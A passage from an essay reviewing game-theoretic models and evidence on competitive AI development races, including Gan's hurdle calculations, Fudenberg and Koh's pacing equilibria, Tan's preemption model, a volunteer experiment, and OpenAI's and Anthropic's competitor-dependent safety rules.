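| Part of the gap due to the prize (average of both orders) | 65% | 44% |

There is less danger here for a month of delay to remove, so a much weaker prize is enough to keep the labs at full speed. A year's head start needs to multiply a lab's odds by only about 1.12. Racing labs still demand about seven times as much added safety for a month of delay as a common rule would require.

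If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, the labs race at full speed even without a prize. At 10 percent, a month of delay at full speed adds 0.63 percent in safety, but three labs without a prize already demand 0.75 percent. This case may matter more than the headline one, because Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, though those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff. Among people who believe such figures, adding labs still shortens the delay, but mainly because each lab ignores the others' losses.

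### Why complete sharing ends the race

Gan's result that complete and immediate publication ends the race seems to contradict the loop, in which the spread of knowledge makes developers hurry.

If every lab publishes its capability findings at once, they share one frontier, which moves with the average of their research. A research cut that would have delayed one of three labs by a month now delays all three by a third of a month, without changing any lab's chance of winning the prize. The lab making the cut loses a third of *r* through discounting, and the hazard falls by a third of V, so it accepts the cut whenever V is at least *r*, the same threshold as under a common rule. Extra research doesn't help a lab get ahead either, since the other labs have the results immediately.

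A shared frontier removes more of the pressure than abolishing the prize would. Without a prize, labs with separate frontiers still have a hurdle of *N·r*, because the lab that waits bears the whole delay but shares the added safety with the other labs. With a shared frontier, the labs share the delay too.

The argument assumes that all the labs fear the same catastrophe equally. Sharing removes a careful lab's reason to hurry, but it also lets a careless lab's research speed up the careful one. Suppose that two of the three labs stop capability research, while the third doesn't believe in the danger, puts 95 percent of its computing power into that research and publishes everything. The average share of computing power spent on capability research is still almost 32 percent. By Gan's formulas, all three labs would then get through the takeoff period in about 21 months, with a risk of nearly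 70 percent.

In practice, sharing is also late and incomplete. A lab gets a head start if it publishes its findings after a few months or keeps some of them private, and this restores part of the contest. Distillation and staff movement are even further from ideal sharing, because they help followers without assuring the leader that it will see the followers' work in return.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a foreign country that starts six months behind the leader and gets about four fifths of its early progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leading country stops, the follower catches up in 12 months. If discoveries reached the follower at half the rate, the leader could pause for 15.2 months, and the global risk after the longest possible pause would be 18 percent instead of 29. The spread of knowledge shortens the delay in this case, as the loop predicts, because the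 follower keeps racing and shares nothing in return.

A common rule that binds only the leading country's labs has the same problem. At the 0.06 percent share, the follower overtakes them after about 13.6 months. The best constant share that keeps them ahead is 2.5 percent, which leaves a 57 percent risk of catastrophe, more than half of it from the follower's systems.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) is more optimistic because the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, an advantage Parrack expects to matter more as AI improves. How long the leader could halt before being caught depends on how much the extra computing power speeds up research. In Gan's scenario, quadrupling computing power only doubles research speed, so a ninefold advantage makes the leader three times as fast. By Gan's figures, a follower working at a third of the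 leader's speed would catch a halted leader in eight or nine months. If research speed rose in proportion to computing power, catching up would take about a year.

### How much rests on the inputs

Most of the numbers come from a hypothetical scenario meant to illustrate a policy. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the 18-month takeoff, the 75 percent risk and the three companies "for the sake of example" and describes both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment as highly uncertain.

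They also suggest that the risk could fall to around 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treats this figure as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period and uses it to work out how fast safety research reduces risk. But an assessment regime would also reduce risk in other ways, such as by making companies withdraw a model that misbehaves. If a pause alone achieved less, V would be lower at full speed and labs would be less willing to wait. With safety research three quarters as productive, Gan's racing labs go to 95 percent research and the risk rises to 89 percent.

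More productive safety research lowers risk, but the labs use some of the gain to go faster. When Gan makes safety research 25 percent more productive, risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept the same pace. Instead, they raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, and risk falls only to 66 percent.

The racing speed is an assumption too. Gan sets the research share at 50 percent and then solves for the κ that makes labs choose it, so he can't use the model to test whether a commercial prize explains how fast companies move. The true share is hard to check from outside. A sample disclosure form in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives 64 percent to capability research and 4 percent to other research, but those figures are also illustrative. Fitting the race to a 75 percent share instead of 25 percent raises the overall risk only from 66 to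 79 percent.

The strength of the contest, κ, matters more. Sweet (2026), in *Who'll win AI race?*, reports that the economist Jason Furman expects being first to matter only in some areas. If κ were half as large, three labs would put 8 percent into research, take 29 months and run a 49 percent risk. If κ were twice as large, they would race at the 95 percent limit.

A higher hurdle also produces a faster race only if V rises with speed, which it may not. If takeoff lasts nine months, the same 75 percent risk is concentrated in half the time. At full speed, an extra month of exposure to dangerous models then adds 6.4 percent instead of 2.6, and V peaks at a research share of 16 percent. A lab whose rivals are at 50 percent would do better either by slowing almost to a stop or by going as fast as it could, so the order of the three hurdles no longer determines the order of the speeds.

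#### When each lab brings its own danger

The claim that more labs mean a higher hurdle depends on how Gan counts hazard. He divides a fixed total hazard among the labs, so adding a fourth lab makes each of the other three less dangerous at a given speed. This isolates the effect of competition on incentives, but it is an odd way to describe a new company with its own chips and untested system. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead divide a fixed pool of resources among the firms, while each lab in Gan's model keeps its own resources.

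If each lab brings a fixed hazard, the hurdle is 7.5 percent with two labs, 8.3 with three, 8.0 with four and 7.5 again with five. A lab can no longer discount its own part in the danger as more labs join, and the prize matters less to each lab because the others' businesses dilute it. Each lab in a group of five therefore goes no faster than each lab in a pair, with about 35 percent of its computing power in research. The total risk still grows, from about 56 percent with two labs to about 87 percent with five. Under this assumption, competitors beyond the third add to the risk without making any single lab less patient, so only the first few arrivals support the claim that competition shortens the delay labs accept.

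### If the prize is a better future

The labs in Gan's model want commercial leadership, but the same mathematics can describe a developer that wants to influence how the future goes. *B* is then the value the developer places on a safe future shaped by a rival, and Π is the extra value it places on shaping that future itself. The size of Π relative to *B* determines the enmity *e*. When Π is three times *B*, a rival's success is worth a quarter as much to the developer as its own, so *e* is 0.75.

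A developer like this also counts everyone's losses in a catastrophe. If each lab's system brings an equal part of the benefits of AI, a month's delay by one lab postpones 1/*N* of them and removes V/*N* of the hazard, so the term *N·r* shrinks to *r*. The hurdle becomes

r + κ(N − 1)·e / (N − (N − 1)e)

With κ still at 0.075, this gives:

| Enmity | 2 labs | 3 labs | 10 labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
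| 0.1 | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| 0.25 | 1.3% | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| 0.75 | 4.8% | 7.8% | 15.8% |

Good intentions alone barely lower the hurdle. A developer that counts the whole world's losses, but thinks a future in a rival's hands would be worth only a quarter as much, has a hurdle of 7.8 percent, compared with 8.3 percent for Gan's commercial lab. Thinking better of its rivals lowers a developer's hurdle more. At an enmity of 0.1, a developer is only slightly less patient with ten labs competing than with two.

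No one knows what value of *e* is realistic. In his paper on agreements between countries, Gan assumes that control of the outcome is worth four times as much as survival without control, and writes that no evidence guides this choice. The right κ is also unclear, since a head start might matter much more for shaping the future than for winning customers. If the first system to finish could prevent the others from having any influence, κ would be very large, and even slight enmity would produce a high hurdle.

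The formula also leaves out distrust. Gan's labs are all equally dangerous at the same speed, and finishing first doesn't stop anyone else, so a developer has no reason to hurry to protect the world from a careless rival. In the earlier stopping example, the size of that incentive was *m·h·*(*q* − *p*), in roughly the same units as the hurdle. Suppose a developer's own system carries a 20 percent risk, and each of two rivals has a 1 percent monthly chance of deploying a system that carries a 40 percent risk. Distrust would then add about 0.4 percentage points a month to the developer's hurdle. That is small next to 7.8 percent, but it would more than double the hurdle of a developer with no enmity.

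For that developer, the choice of *r* also matters. Someone who cares mainly about the very long run would set it close to zero, since a few months hardly change the value of a future lasting millions of years. Bostrom (2026) considers the timing of superintelligence for people who already exist, many of whom will die without the medical advances it might bring. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. For many settings of his model, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. A developer that agreed with him would accept less delay than it would under Gan's common rule, even without competitors.

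## When competitors hold back without being forced

The labs in Gan's model choose a research share once and keep it. Real companies can watch one another and change speed at any time, so each can slow down for as long as its rival does. Some of their leaders have said they would like to. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, recounts that an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so". Dario Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Economists have studied when firms would hold back without such an agreement, and they disagree about whether greater danger makes restraint more likely.

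### Two firms and a safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose a speed of development at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between zero and one. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits, and this risk may grow with the distance from the threshold. Each firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

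Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. A firm that follows the racing strategy always develops at full speed. The pacing strategy depends on where the firms are:

- **Level firms** race up to the threshold and then advance with it at speed *g*. If they are a little above it, they pause until it catches up. If they are far above it, they race.
- **A firm that is behind** races until it catches up.
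- **A firm that is ahead** may race to some chosen distance above the threshold, and then pauses until either the threshold or its rival reaches it. If safety is too far behind, it never pauses.

Which strategy lasts depends on what slowing down costs. Suppose the hazard is the same, λ, at any distance above the threshold. A leader that slows from full speed to *g* loses profit growth of (1 − *g*)α, and it avoids the hazard until its rival catches up. If the rival slows down as well, the leader also escapes some of the damage that the rival's progress would have done to its profits, so the cost falls to (1 − *g*)(α − β). This gives three regions:

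- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), slowing down costs more than it saves even when both firms do it, and they race.
- If λ is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, slowing down pays only if the rival joins in. Racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never will, so racing is no longer an equilibrium.

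When the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the growing hazard.

#### A worked case

One of their examples doesn't specify a unit of time. If the unit is ten years, a racing firm's progress raises its own profit by about 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's by about 10 percent. Both firms discount the future at 30 percent a year, and safety advances at half of full speed. The two cutoffs are then hazards of 5 and 10 percent a year.

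If both firms pace along the threshold, each is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.05), or 4 years of its current profit. If both race, each is worth 1/(0.20 + λ).

| Hazard above the threshold | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibrium | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 4.0 years of profit | 4.3 | Racing | 26% |
| 9% a year | 4.0 | 3.4 | Either | 59% |
| 15% a year | 4.0 | 2.9 | Pacing | 78% |

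A less dangerous technology can therefore lead to more disasters. If racing carries a 3 percent annual risk of disaster, the firms race and face a 26 percent risk over ten years, while at 15 percent a year they pace and face none. Both firms earn more by racing at 3 percent, so the problem is that they ignore the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, not that they fail to coordinate.

At 9 percent, the outcome depends on what each firm expects. Suppose one firm is on the threshold with a lead equal to one year of racing. If it slows down, its rival catches up after two years. Slowing down is worth 3.70 years of profit to the leader if the rival then paces alongside it, and 3.40 if the rival keeps racing and the leader has to start racing again. Racing from the beginning is worth 3.45. By these figures, slowing down is worth trying if the leader sees at least a 17 percent chance that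 its rival will join in.

The model also gives the longest delay firms will accept when both are already above the threshold, where the danger continues while they pause. At a hazard of 9 percent, they will wait up to about 15 months for safety to catch up, and at 15 percent, up to about 27 months. If safety needs longer than that, they keep racing. Firms that have gone too far ahead of safety may therefore never stop, even though they would have been willing to pace from the start.

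#### What makes pacing easier

Faster safety progress helps because firms that pace give up less growth. In the worked case with a 9 percent hazard, racing is an equilibrium and pacing is not if safety advances at less than a tenth of full speed. Above 55 percent, racing is no longer an equilibrium. But faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous. If the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance past the threshold, firms that race only slightly faster than safety advances stay close to the threshold for a long time. Racing can then remain an equilibrium no matter how closely safety keeps up.

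A higher hazard favours pacing because it reduces the value of racing. Patience favours pacing if the hazard grows during the race, since a patient firm gives more weight to the later, more dangerous years. If the hazard is constant, patience does not affect the two cutoffs.

Firms can also hold each other back by threatening to race. Each firm paces as long as the other always has, and races forever after any breach. When the hazard is moderate, the threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races. But firms that cooperate for profit do not always cooperate for safety. Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms are patient enough and the hazard is low enough, both can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

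The discussion so far concerns two firms, but Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* shows that restraint can work among more firms if each immediately sees the others stop. In the paper's model, a firm that stops can never restart, and the danger ends when every firm has stopped. At a certain level of technology, the last firm still developing would choose to stop by itself. The second-to-last firm knows this, so it can safely stop at that level too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier firm, back to the first.

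Even when firms coordinate perfectly, adding more of them raises the level of danger at which they stop. In one example, firms divide a market according to the strength of their technology, and two firms stop by the time the hazard reaches 0.8 per unit of time. If the same formula is extended to ten firms, they may continue until the hazard reaches 1.2. A firm with a small share of the market has more to gain from an improvement, so it tolerates more danger.

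### Why a larger catastrophe may not deter anyone

The finance scholar David Tan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which he revised in May 2026. Two players can each deploy an AGI worth *V*, at a cost *I*. It is safe with probability π and otherwise causes a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*, whoever deployed it. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

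- **For deploying first:** πV − (1 − π)D − I
- **For letting the rival deploy:** −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe cancels out because it appears in both lines. Suppose *V* is 5, *I* is 1, *D* is 20 and the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe. Deploying is worth −1 and waiting is worth −4, so the player deploys at an expected loss. If the catastrophe is five times as bad, the payoffs are −17 and −20, and deploying is still better by 3.

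Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region". In the example, it runs from a *V* of 1.25, above which deploying is better than letting the rival deploy, to 6.25, above which deploying is worthwhile in itself. The larger catastrophe leaves the lower limit at 1.25 but raises the upper one to 26.25, so players deploy at a loss in more cases.

For the same reason, Tan expects "warning shots", meaning serious but survivable disasters, to fail as a deterrent, because the winner would still take everything. This follows if players learn from a warning shot only that *D* is large. If they also conclude that their own systems are less likely to work, they have a reason to wait under Tan's formula. Halving π from 80 to 40 percent doubles the value at which they deploy, from 1.25 to 2.5, though this makes no difference if the prize is already far larger. In Fudenberg and Koh's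 model, by contrast, a warning shot that raised the firms' estimate of the hazard from 3 to 15 percent a year would turn a race into joint pacing.

#### The assumptions behind the disagreement

Tan's comparison and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* differ mainly in what happens when a player waits. In Tan's comparison, the rival deploys at once with the same chance of disaster, so waiting makes nobody safer. If waiting meant that nobody deployed, the player in the example would get 0 from waiting instead of −4, and would not choose to deploy for −1. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader's own speed determines the hazard, so slowing down reduces the danger, at least until its rival catches up.

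Tan defends the assumption by pointing out that his model describes a race already under way, where a rival accelerates by default. He contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players decide beforehand whether to race. In their model, mutual restraint is stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first.

Restraint also depends on how much better it is to win than to lose. In Fudenberg and Koh's model both firms keep earning money, while in Tan's the loser gets nothing. If Tan's players split the benefits of a safe AGI equally, neither gains by deploying first and the suicide region disappears. In the example, the loser would need about 44 percent of the benefits to prevent deployment that leaves the two players worse off in total. A penalty that falls only on whoever deploys an unsafe system would also work, because it does not cancel out.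 To have its full effect, the penalty would have to be twice *D*, the cost of a global catastrophe, and Tan accepts that nobody could post that much collateral.

Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to the situation today, in which companies release one AI system after another and have months to respond to each other. Tan's model fits better if a single deployment would settle the outcome and a rival is about to make that deployment. A company might reasonably expect to move from the first situation to the second.

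In Tan's model, distrust gives well-intentioned developers another reason to deploy first. Suppose a developer thinks its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 75 percent. The catastrophe then no longer cancels out of the developer's decision, and deploying first gains an extra *D* × 0.05, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". When *D* is 20, this premium equals the cost of deployment, so the developer would deploy first even if the prize were worth almost nothing. When *D* is 100, the premium is five times as large. The developers most afraid of a catastrophe therefore have the most reason to hurry, if they are right about their rivals and cannot persuade them to wait.

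### A prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that the AI race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt once the risk of catastrophe is high enough. People who think a slowdown is impossible often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. In a stag hunt, each player prefers to cooperate if the other does.

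The essay assumes that two equally capable players compete, that losing is as bad as winning is good, and that nothing changes if neither builds. The table below applies the essay's definitions to an invented case and shows the developer's own payoff, with winning worth 10, losing −10 and a catastrophe −90.

| What the two players do | Prisoner's dilemma (5% risk) | Stag hunt (20% risk) |
|---|---|---|
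| Both wait | 0 | 0 |
| The developer builds, its rival waits | 5 | −10 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |
| The developer waits, its rival builds | −14 | −26 |

At a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, building is better whatever the rival does, but at 20 percent it is better only if the rival builds too. The change comes at a risk of W/(W + |D|), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* that of a catastrophe. Above this threshold, which is 10 percent here, a player with no competitor would not want to build. The threshold does not depend on how bad losing would be, so fear of a rival's victory cannot by itself turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

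The size of the risk does affect how much trust the players need. In the 20 percent case, a developer should wait only if it sees at least a 44 percent chance that its rival will wait too. At a risk of 12 percent, just past the crossover, that chance must be about 81 percent. Such confidence is harder to reach with more rivals because, as in the unilateralist's curse, any one of them can end the restraint by going ahead.

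Whether competitors hold back also depends on how good winning would be. One commenter on the essay suggests that winning could be better than a catastrophe would be bad, since the winner might shape the whole future, and that leaders might hope to escape death from old age. If winning were as good as a catastrophe is bad, the crossover would be at 50 percent, roughly the figure given by one of the people the essay criticises. According to the essay, government leaders mostly don't think about life extension when they make these decisions, but the heads of AI companies might. Amodei and Musk have put the risk at 10 percent or more. Whether that makes the race a stag hunt for them depends on how they weigh winning against a catastrophe, a comparison neither has made in public in these terms.

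*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that the danger can change the rivals' incentives. Its model of the United States and China begins as a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides sabotage each other. Powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike all make the situation less stable. Conditions for cooperation begin to appear only when Root adds existential risks that accumulate over time.

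### When a moratorium would suit a state

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when two self-interested states would stop racing to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in almost every field. In its model, a state that races moves faster but runs a 15 percent risk of losing control if it wins, while a state that pauses runs no such risk. *C* is the harm from losing control, expressed as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely.

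For two equally capable states, the formulas give two thresholds for *C*. Each state prefers to pause if the other does when *C* is above the lower threshold, and prefers to pause even if the other races when *C* is above the higher one.

| Situation | Pause if the other pauses | Pause whatever the other does |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, fairly predictable race | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
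| Winner takes all, less predictable race | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the benefit, fairly predictable race | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

Between the two values, the states are in a stag hunt. Pausing becomes attractive at a lower *C* when the winner's advantage is smaller or the race is less predictable, because a state then gains less by cutting corners.

A different problem arises when one state is ahead of the other. Suppose the race is fairly predictable, the winner takes all, and the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both did the same thing. The leader then pauses when *C* is above about 1.4, whatever its rival does, but the follower pauses only when *C* is above about 3.6. Between these values, the follower uses the leader's pause to try to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion", and a careful developer with a long lead has to fear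 it from a less worried rival.

Unlike in Tan's model, the shared catastrophe doesn't cancel out here, because a state that pauses may still win and would then win safely. The word "moratorium" is also somewhat misleading, because when both states pause, one of them still builds a safe superintelligence and collects the prize. A real moratorium would postpone that prize, perhaps for a long time, and would probably be harder to sustain than the formulas imply.

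Roussel and colleagues think states increasingly see loss of control as costly, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the new safety institutes. This evidence supports the claim that concern has grown, but it doesn't establish whether any government's *C* is above 1.6. They also expect a moratorium to be less attractive when more than two states compete. Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe.

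### Whether it helps to know what rivals can do

Companies use their models internally before they release them, so a company may speed up for some time before a rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh include this delay in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* by letting each firm see the other's capability only after a fixed lag. A firm that stops holding back can then race unnoticed and build a lead that its rival's later response cannot undo.

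In the worked example with a constant hazard of 9 percent a year, pacing survives a lag of up to about six years. At 6 percent, it survives a lag of only up to about ten and a half months. At hazards above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when the firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators inside the companies could shorten the lag. Their model leaves out harm a system might do before release.

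Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model seems to point the other way. Its teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, and when capability matters much more than risk-taking, two teams are in more danger if they know each other's capability as well as their own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, trace the danger of knowing about rivals to an assumption that the team with the best performance always wins. They replace this with a probability:

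Pr(team 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

Here *k* is a team's capability minus its precautions, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A team with an advantage of 0.1 has a 55 percent chance of winning if *m* is 2 and a 65 percent chance if *m* is 6. As *m* grows without limit, the chance approaches 100 percent, as in the 2013 model.

Learning a rival's capability leads teams to compete less if they are far apart, but to cut precautions to get ahead if they are close. As the race becomes less decisive, cutting precautions gains less, and teams that know they are close become careful again faster than teams that know only their own capability. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m*, the decisiveness of the race, is above about 6. Knowing nothing is always at least as safe as knowing only one's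 own capability.

They expect a race to be decisive when the technology is a new version of an existing one, and less so when researchers must search widely for an idea that works. By this standard, close rivals should worry about comparing their progress when they are racing to scale up known methods. Sharing that information is safer when the race depends on an unknown breakthrough.

Their historical examples show both effects. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had 4. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals did not race to match it. These cases illustrate the model more than they test it. The missile race, for instance, may show the danger of false information as much as the danger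 of secrecy.

The two models also deal with different kinds of knowledge. Armstrong's teams learn about their relative strength but choose only once, so they can use what they learn to compete but not to cooperate. Such information can lead close rivals to race, especially if they get only one chance to act. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see whether a rival is keeping to a slower pace and respond if it isn't, so each can hold back on the condition that its rivals do too. More secrecy about released models would therefore do little to prevent a race among the leading AI companies, while secrecy about their current pace makes it harder for any of them to slow down.

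Even information about conduct can backfire when trust is low. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider a firm that is unsure whether its rival would ever stop. In their example, with a year as the unit of time, the hazard is 1 a year, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster in the first year. Suppose each firm sees only a 10 percent chance that the other is willing to stop. By their formulas:

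- **If firms take two years on average to notice that a rival has stopped,** both stopping at once is an equilibrium, although racing forever is another.
- **If they take 15 months,** racing forever is the only outcome. Checking on the rival has become cheap enough that each firm would rather wait for proof than stop first.
- **If they take less than about 10 months,** racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm that stops first can expect a willing rival to follow soon enough.

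A modest improvement in monitoring can therefore do harm that a larger improvement would undo. Tan expects a similar reversal near the end of a race. Reliable monitoring lets a leader take its time while it can see that its rival is far from deployment. But a follower that learns the leader is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system, since it has nothing to lose by trying. Tan would therefore combine monitoring with a guaranteed share of the benefits for whoever comes second.

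## How people and AI labs behave under competition

In the models so far, developers work out their best response to one another and choose it. Real people may not, and companies respond to investors, staff and governments as well as rivals. The evidence on what people and companies do comes from an experiment with paid volunteers and from the leading AI companies' written safety rules and decisions to hurry or wait.

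### An experiment with pairs of volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 volunteers online to play companies racing in pairs to develop a technology, and 340 finished. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and also paid more, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

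A player who had played unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, but only after winning or tying. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds played unsafe multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For example, a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk under the 60 percent maximum.

The table gives a player's expected earnings in a nine-round race, calculated from these rules, and how often participants chose unsafe development from the second round on.

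| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe round against a rival who is always safe | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 units | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

Even under the 90 percent maximum, a player facing a safe rival could raise its expected earnings from 59 to 99 units by playing a single unsafe round, because half a step is enough to win. But the rival has the same incentive, and if both play unsafe every round, they end up with 7 units each.

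Participants played about as safely under the 60 percent maximum as under the 90 percent one, and the two groups differed by only about 0.03 standard deviations. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted, before collecting any data, that the 90 percent group would play more safely. Participants' general attitude to risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, also did not predict their play.

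The 10 percent group chose unsafe development more often, by about a third of a standard deviation. However, the researchers added this group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other two groups. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for nationality and other personal characteristics. So a ninefold increase in the maximum risk reduced unsafe play by eight percentage points at most.

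#### Responding to the rival

The best predictor of a participant's choice was the rival's previous choice. The odds that a participant would play unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. That would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent.

The researchers had not registered this prediction in advance. They also warn against treating the association as causal, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race. For example, a rival's unsafe move may be a reply to something the participant did two rounds earlier. Still, the association was strong in the main analysis and significant in every version that included it. It fell just short of significance in the separate, preplanned analysis (p = 0.057).

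The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is much weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step by which a participant was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant without controlling for the participant's first-round choice (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just played unsafe, the estimated relationship was reversed, and those who were ahead were slightly more likely to play unsafe again. One reason may be that people who like unsafe play tend to be ahead because of it, which would hide some of the effect of falling behind.

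The setback could hit only players who won or tied, so someone certain to lose could play unsafe at no risk and earn an extra 1.4 units a round. Participants who were far behind may have played unsafe because they noticed this, rather than because they feared losing. A real company in last place doesn't have this protection, since its system can cause a catastrophe whether or not it wins the market.

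Fernández Domingos and Han also compared four simple strategies in a mathematical version of the game. Under the 90 percent maximum, beginning safely and then copying the rival's last move is the only one of the four that is an equilibrium. Under the lower maximums, beginning with an unsafe move is better. Two players who copy each other can stay safe indefinitely, but if one starts unsafe, the other will copy that move. Many participants in the experiment started unsafe, and those who did were somewhat more likely to play unsafe later.

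#### How far this applies to companies

The experiment supports one part of the loop, in which a developer hurries after seeing a rival hurry. It can't show that competition caused the unsafe play, because every participant had exactly one rival and the researchers never compared them with people who had no rivals or four.

It also leaves out the motive that matters most for well-intentioned developers, which is to win in order to protect others from a careless rival. Players had no such reason to win, because an unsafe player risked only their own earnings. The participants were also individuals playing for a few pounds over about 20 minutes, whereas a company has safety staff who can object and a board that can overrule its chief executive, and it can negotiate with its rivals. A company also knows less about its rivals, since it sees mostly what they release, while participants could see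 their rival's last choice and accumulated risk.

### Written rules that refer to rivals

Several AI companies publish rules for when they will add safeguards to a model or hold it back. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all take account of what their rivals do, in different ways.

#### OpenAI

In an April 2025 update to its rules, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It set four conditions for doing so: it must confirm that the risks in the world have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, conclude that looser requirements would not make severe harm much more likely, and go on holding its safeguards at "a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that critics immediately objected to the clause.

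The clause lets OpenAI relax its safety requirements only after a rival has acted. Fear that a rival is about to act, which usually drives the loop, isn't enough. But carelessness could still spread, since a single bad release by a rival would let OpenAI lower the requirements for its own models. The promise to announce any adjustment is an important protection because outsiders could at least see when it happened.

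The wording may change, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

#### Anthropic

Anthropic changed its rules more fundamentally. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0 on February 24, 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer.

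Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force from July 8, 2026, gives the full reasoning. If one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This reasoning is close to the third link of the loop, and it comes from one of the companies that link is supposed to describe. Anthropic adds that the situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. It therefore gave up the commitment because of what it expected competitors to do.

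The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations by itself. An appendix lists three promises that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or that double the pace of AI progress.

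| What Anthropic has good evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor is about to | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | To delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
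| A competitor has a much better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to adopt | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The promise in the top row ties the acceptable delay to the developer's lead, much like the idea of burning a lead. The developer is no longer obliged to wait once its lead runs out.

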